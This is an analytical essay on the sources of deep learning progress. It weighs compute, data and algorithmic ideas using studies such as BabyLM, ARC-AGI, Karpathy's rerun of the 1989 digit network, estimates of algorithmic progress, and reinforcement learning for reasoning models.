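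TabPFN has mostly beaten boosted trees in independent comparisons. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, and XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, averaged 0.828. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost beat TabPFN-3 on two sets of intensive-care records, scoring 0.819 against 0.792 on one and 0.792 against 0.759 on the other, while TabPFN-3 won on smaller datasets about diabetes and heart disease.

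Other methods could do as well as deep learning on tabular data, and for a long time they did better. Deep networks have had their largest lead on images and text, where a single pixel or letter means very little by itself, so a learner has to construct its features.

### Children and language models

Deep learning can also be compared with human learning. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words. Large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, and they still do worse than people on many tests. Some researchers conclude that networks lack the right biases. That conclusion would be hard to avoid if children and networks learned from the same kind of evidence and children needed a thousandth as much.

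But children and language models learn from different evidence. Children also see what people are talking about, and they can ask questions and get answers. Language models have to learn facts, computer code and many languages along with grammar. Their developers also aim for the best result per unit of computation, and until recently new text was easy to get, so they had little reason to use less of it.

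The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much networks can improve when training text is scarce. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which limit training to 10 million and 100 million words. The first round drew more than 30 entries. The winners used a modified transformer called LTG-BERT and scored higher on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried presenting easier text first, as a parent might, but most gained little. So part of the gap between networks and children came from how developers had designed and trained the networks, and developers could narrow it without giving up deep learning. But the tests focus on grammar and language understanding, and a model trained on so few words can't know much about the world.

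Researchers have continued to study how models learn from a fixed amount of data. Prabhudesai and colleagues' diffusion models learned more than next-token models from 100 million tokens, which is somewhat less language than a child receives, but they went through the data 500 times. Children don't hear every sentence 500 times, so people must learn more from each sentence in some other way or draw on other sources.

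### Chollet's ARC tests

The AI researcher François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks, rather than how much it already knows. In the first two versions, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the test-taker applies it to a new grid. Sceptics saw these puzzles as a good example of what deep learning couldn't do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version, and that members of the public could solve every task in the second without training. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the second version.

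The third version is a set of small games without instructions. Players have to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all of the games, while the best AI models scored under 1% in March 2026. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% | |
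| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the 100% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure of 70.3%. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The model's weights are the same in both, so the difference of about 30 points reflects how well it keeps track of a long game more than whether it can work out the rules.

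GPT-6 Astra also needed little experience of each game. On the adapted set-up, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. These results make it hard to argue that deep networks can't learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples.

The results are much weaker evidence about the biases that a network has before training. The test counts actions within a game but not the enormous amount of earlier text and practice, which may have included similar puzzles. People also have years of experience, but they have read far less text. Like TabPFN, the model had learned from a great deal of data how to learn quickly from a little. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and doesn't regard a perfect score as proof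 of general intelligence. To compare the starting biases of networks and people, a test would also have to limit what the system had learned beforehand, as BabyLM does by limiting the number of words used in training.

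## How much of the later progress came from later ideas

Deep learning was already in use in 1989, so the progress since then came from more data, more compute and later ideas. Researchers have tried to measure how much the later ideas contributed by adding new methods to an old system, and by comparing how much compute old and new methods need to reach the same result.

### A 1989 network with modern methods

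In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt the network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It has 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. The original took three days to train on a workstation and got 5.0% of the test images wrong. The dataset is probably lost, so Karpathy shrank images from MNIST to the same size. His copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and got 4.09% of its test images wrong.

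He then added methods that had become standard since 1989, one after another, without enlarging the network:

| Change, added to those above it | Test error |
|---|---|
| None (the reproduction) | 4.09% |
| The loss now usual for classification | 4.38% |
| Adam with a small weight penalty | 3.59% |
| Shifting training images by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 1.59% |

Together, the changes removed about 60% of the errors, though training took almost four times as long. More than half of the improvement came from shifting the images, a form of data augmentation. On its own, the new loss let the network fit every training image but slightly raised its test error, and switching to ReLUs in the original network brought little improvement.

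Karpathy also tried more data. With 50,000 images, about seven times as many, the error was 2.74% using the 1989 methods and 1.25% using the modern ones. The methods therefore helped more than the data did, but their exact share depends on which change one counts first. Measured by ratios of error, the methods account for 80% of the improvement if counted first and 66% if counted second. With the modern methods, the extra data lowered the error from 1.59% to 1.25%, a difference of only about seven test images, so much of that drop could be due to chance.

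*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites the rerun as evidence that better training techniques were important to progress in computer vision. The rerun also gives some support to the view that deep learning was the one breakthrough, because the original recipe already read 95% of the digits correctly. The later ideas were each modest refinements, though together they more than halved the remaining errors.

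But a network this small can't show the value of ideas that help mainly at scale. A vision transformer of about the same size did worse than the convolutional network. Residual connections and normalisation help to stabilise the training of large networks, but this network didn't need that help. Karpathy thought that further large gains would have required a bigger network, and therefore a bigger computer than anyone had in 1989.

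### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare ideas across systems of very different sizes by measuring how much compute each idea saves. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. For example, Ho and colleagues cite an earlier finding that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet with 1/44 of the compute AlexNet had used in 2012, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 44.

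The gain need not be the same at every scale. Suppose that the old method's error, above the floor that no method can beat, falls as *A*/*C<sup>a</sup>* with compute *C*, and the new method's as *B*/*C<sup>b</sup>*. Setting the two errors equal shows that the old method with compute *C* does as well as the new one with *C*/*f*(*C*), where

$$f(C)=\left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b}C^{\,1-a/b}.$$

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same multiple at any amount of compute *C*. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute, so an idea that looks unimpressive in a small experiment can yield a several-hundredfold gain in a large one.

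### The estimate of 22,000

Ho and colleagues applied this measure to language models. They collected test results for 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, on text from Wikipedia and an older standard collection. They then fitted a scaling law in which a given number of weights, or a given amount of data, counts for more each year. In year *Y*, for instance, *N* weights count as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=N\,e^{\alpha(Y-Y_0)},$$

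where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a reference year and α is the rate of progress. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the total at about 22,000-fold over the whole period. The compute that developers used grew about ten-millionfold, so even with this large figure, Ho and colleagues credited compute with more of the improvement. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would get about 38%.

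The estimate depends on the strong assumption that methods improve smoothly over time and equally for all developers. The developers with the most compute may also have had the best methods, and the two effects are hard to separate in the regression. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, conceded that this might be a devastating rebuttal of his own result. He still thought that the compute needed for a given capability was falling severalfold each year.

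### Where the gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas produced the figure of 22,000 by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. They tested newer activation functions, ways of encoding position, normalisation, schedules for the size of the training steps, and optimisers. Each of these reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of two.

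Gundlach and colleagues also compared transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for text before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Replacing it with a transformer and adding all the other changes gave a combined 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding generous estimates from other studies for ideas they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

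The missing factor could come from ideas that help more at larger scales. To look for such ideas, the researchers trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and fitted an exponent that describes how fast error falls as compute grows.

| Network | Compute exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with components from around 2017 | 0.089 |
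| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

Switching from the LSTM to the transformer improved the scaling exponent, and later refinements hardly affected it. The exponent is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the modern transformer's compute advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

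The 2022 scaling law corrected the balance between model size and data, and this correction also becomes more valuable with scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, it is worth a factor of about 1.2 at 10<sup>20</sup> operations, 3.4 at 10<sup>22</sup> and 18 at 10<sup>24</sup>.

They then extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, their figure for a leading model in 2023:

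| Idea | Compute-equivalent gain in 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else in the tally | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The last group includes mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their weights for each token. Gundlach and colleagues credit them with a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone for 72%. The total is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small innovations could explain the gap, or the original estimate could be too high.

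### How far to trust the extrapolation

As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The result for 2023 therefore extrapolates from them by a factor of more than 100,000, and over that range small errors in the exponents change the total greatly. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still agreed with the measurements at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. An abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for a 2026 conference gave the total as 6,930, about twice the revised figure.

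The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs. Better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent. But counting operations also leaves out parallel processing, one of the transformer's main practical advantages.

The value of the remaining ideas may not be fixed either. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts networks, with estimated gains of a factor of 7 and a factor of 20, both of which grow with compute. If that is right, an even higher share of progress would depend on scale.

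The main sources of the gain are more certain than its total size. Whichever exponents Gundlach and colleagues tried, the transformer and the rebalancing together accounted for most of the measured gain. This is a problem for Lee's view that deep learning was the only breakthrough, because an LSTM is also deep learning. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, choosing a different architecture within deep learning had produced a gain of hundreds of times by 2023.

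But the transformer may have done more to speed up progress than to make it possible. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and at that pace a 352-fold increase takes a little over four years. A defender of Lee could therefore argue that deep learning would have reached the same results without the transformer, only later and at a much higher cost.

The same result counts against Karpathy's picture of tens of thousands of small eureka moments, at least for efficiency, because most of the small ideas saved little compute. Some mattered in other ways. Better normalisation makes training more stable, and FlashAttention calculates attention faster without changing the number of operations. An idea that stops a large training run from failing may be indispensable and still show almost no compute-equivalent gain.

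### Data against model design

Gundlach and colleagues didn't experiment with the choice of training text, so they couldn't measure how much of the progress came from better data. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Sutskever, and a co-author published an experiment that separated the effect of the data from the effect of the training recipe. For each period between 2019 and 2025, they took a published recipe for training a language model and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered from the web by a classifier trained to pick out useful text.

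They trained models with different combinations of training recipe and text collection, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations per model. Loss on the training text cannot be compared across collections, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. The newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

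Patel and his co-author considered the two gains mostly independent, because a model that added a fixed effect for the recipe to one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. Yet the 2025 recipe and data together gave a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Here too, the improvements were worth less together than their separate values suggest.

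The result fits Betker's claim that the dataset determines how a model behaves, and it suggests that later ideas about networks had a small effect. A factor of 3.7 over six years is about 24% a year. But every recipe in the comparison is a transformer, so the experiment can't measure how much attention or deep learning itself contributed. It therefore supports a modest form of the one-breakthrough view, in which the ideas that came after the transformer were refinements. It gives no reason to credit deep learning with the gain from better data, which came from people who worked out what to collect and discard.

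Scale could change the comparison in either direction. Patel and his co-author think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs feasible, a benefit that wouldn't show up in experiments with small models. They also expect careful selection of training text to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small compute budgets, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

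The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Training on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. The Pile's variety probably helped little with questions in ordinary English. Different data would have done better on a programming test.

### How much of the frontier is compute

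Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared finished models instead of training their own. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. They then fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\beta_0+\beta\log_{10}C+\delta+\nu+\varepsilon.$$

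Here *y* is the score and *C* is the training compute. δ depends on when the model came out and measures progress shared by the whole field. ν depends on the developer, and ε is the remainder specific to the individual model. The fitted β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

Shared progress had a compute-equivalent gain of 7.5 over the two and a half years. The compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold in the same period, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The equation divides the difference between the scores of these two models as follows, in the logarithmic units of its left side:

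| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues use calculations like this to attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

The results differ for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, with shared progress and developers' own methods contributing about equally. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores. However, part of the saving in compute may come from training small models on the outputs of large ones, since the large model's training compute isn't counted in the small model's total.

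The comparison is observational, so it can't fully separate the effect of compute from the effects of whatever came with it. A company that spends 100 times as much on a training run probably also takes more care over the data. The compute figures for many proprietary models are estimates made by outsiders, although leaving those models out did not change the main result.

This finding is the most favourable to the one-breakthrough view. If developers got from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 almost entirely by using more compute, they were exploiting an existing idea, much as Lee described. But the finding covers a short period in which the leading developers already had the transformer and the corrected scaling laws, so it doesn't show that those ideas were unimportant.

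### Why the shares differ

These studies disagree about what contributed most, but they can all be roughly right.

| Study | Starting point | Measure of success | Scale | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Language models of 2012 | Predicting text | Published models up to 2023 | Compute, then algorithms |
| Gundlach and colleagues (algorithms only) | LSTM | Predicting text | Under 30 million weights, extrapolated | The transformer |
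| Patel's experiment (compute held fixed) | GPT-2 and its data, 2019 | Ten easy benchmarks | Up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations | Data |
| Mertens and colleagues | Models of 2022 and 2023 | MMLU-Pro | Up to about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations | Compute |

The credit an idea gets for progress depends on when the comparison starts and how success is measured. The transformer counts as progress only if the comparison begins before 2017. Training on cleaner text about school subjects may hardly improve a model's predictions of old newspaper articles, but it helps with exam questions, so better data accounts for more of the progress when benchmarks are the measure.

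The hardest cases are ideas whose value grows with compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simple example. Suppose the transformer was *N* times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10*N* times as efficient at 2025 scale. If developers had invented nothing in between and only built larger transformers, a method like Ho and colleagues' would still have recorded a tenfold algorithmic improvement.

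Gundlach and colleagues make the same point. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves in efficiency by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so its rate of progress by that comparison is zero. At a fixed budget of only 10<sup>16</sup> operations, they estimate that all the algorithmic progress they reviewed amounts to about a 20-fold gain.

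This also helps to reconcile the transformer's 72% with compute's 80 to 90%. Mertens and colleagues credit compute with everything that follows from β, the slope of the line relating scores to compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer made the slope for predicting text steeper. Some of the progress credited to compute in the first study is therefore credited to the transformer in the second, and it would disappear if either were missing.

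A rough check on costs gives similarly mixed results. In early 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2. Seven years later, Karpathy's small open-source project nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this reduction could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the hardware and 8 from better data. This guess is consistent with the small gains that the experiments found for new methods after the transformer. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' work, likewise puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

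### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

All of these estimates leave out the largest change since 2024, which is that OpenAI's o1 and its successors write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. To train them, developers give a model already trained on text many problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. Mertens and colleagues excluded such models from their main analysis because they had no data on how much compute the models use while reasoning. When they included the ten models they had set aside, they found that progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

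Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much extra pre-training compute would have produced the same gains as the change. The researchers fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which they assumed OpenAI had built from GPT-4o. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. For other pairs of models and for mathematics tests, the gains were equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute for each model.

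That gain has a cost, because long reasoning uses more compute every time someone asks a question. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects with two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the assumption that the second was the first with reasoning training added. He estimated how much better the newer model would do if it wrote no more than the older one, then how much it gained by writing more. The gains, in percentage points, were:

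| Test | At equal length | From longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

By this measure, most of the improvement came from using more compute on each answer. But the measure doesn't cleanly separate the contribution of an idea from that of compute, because the training also taught the model to make good use of up to 30 times as much text. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since the first reasoning models.

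The effect was large enough to speed up the field's progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures of capability. A separate trend for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the old one, fit those three best. They concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

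### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

If training on checked answers only brings out abilities the model already has, pre-training deserves most of the credit. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested whether it does using chess, where they could control everything a model had seen. They trained networks of 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict the moves in human games, and taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a network only if every move in its solution was correct.

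On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong ones. It reliably raised the share of puzzles a model solved on its first attempt. For all but the smallest networks, it hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, which more pre-training often raised. So reinforcement learning produced some new behaviour, but much of its benefit came from making existing abilities more dependable.

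Models with more pre-training also scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and they improved faster during it. A billion-weight language model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern. As the total budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a network of 20 million weights. Shen and colleagues note that a language model can't yet skip pre-training, because a network with random weights would almost never earn a reward.

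Reinforcement learning has its own scaling laws, which resemble those for pre-training only in part. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes performance *R* with an S-shaped curve, which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes as

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the performance before reinforcement learning, *A* is the ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Different training recipes had different ceilings, so a better method can raise the level a model eventually reaches as well as get it there sooner. The recipe with the highest ceiling, 0.61, combined only existing techniques. A run of 100,000 processor hours closely followed the curve the researchers had predicted. However, most runs end long before the ceiling,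 and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that forecasts for mathematics were reliable only up to about twice the compute used to fit the curve.

Lee could call reinforcement learning another application of deep learning, because here it supplies a new training objective for the same kind of network. But the jump in 2024 came from changing what the network was trained to do, rather than from the additional data and larger network that Altman's version of the view emphasises. Epoch AI estimates that this change helped about as much as using ten times more pre-training compute.
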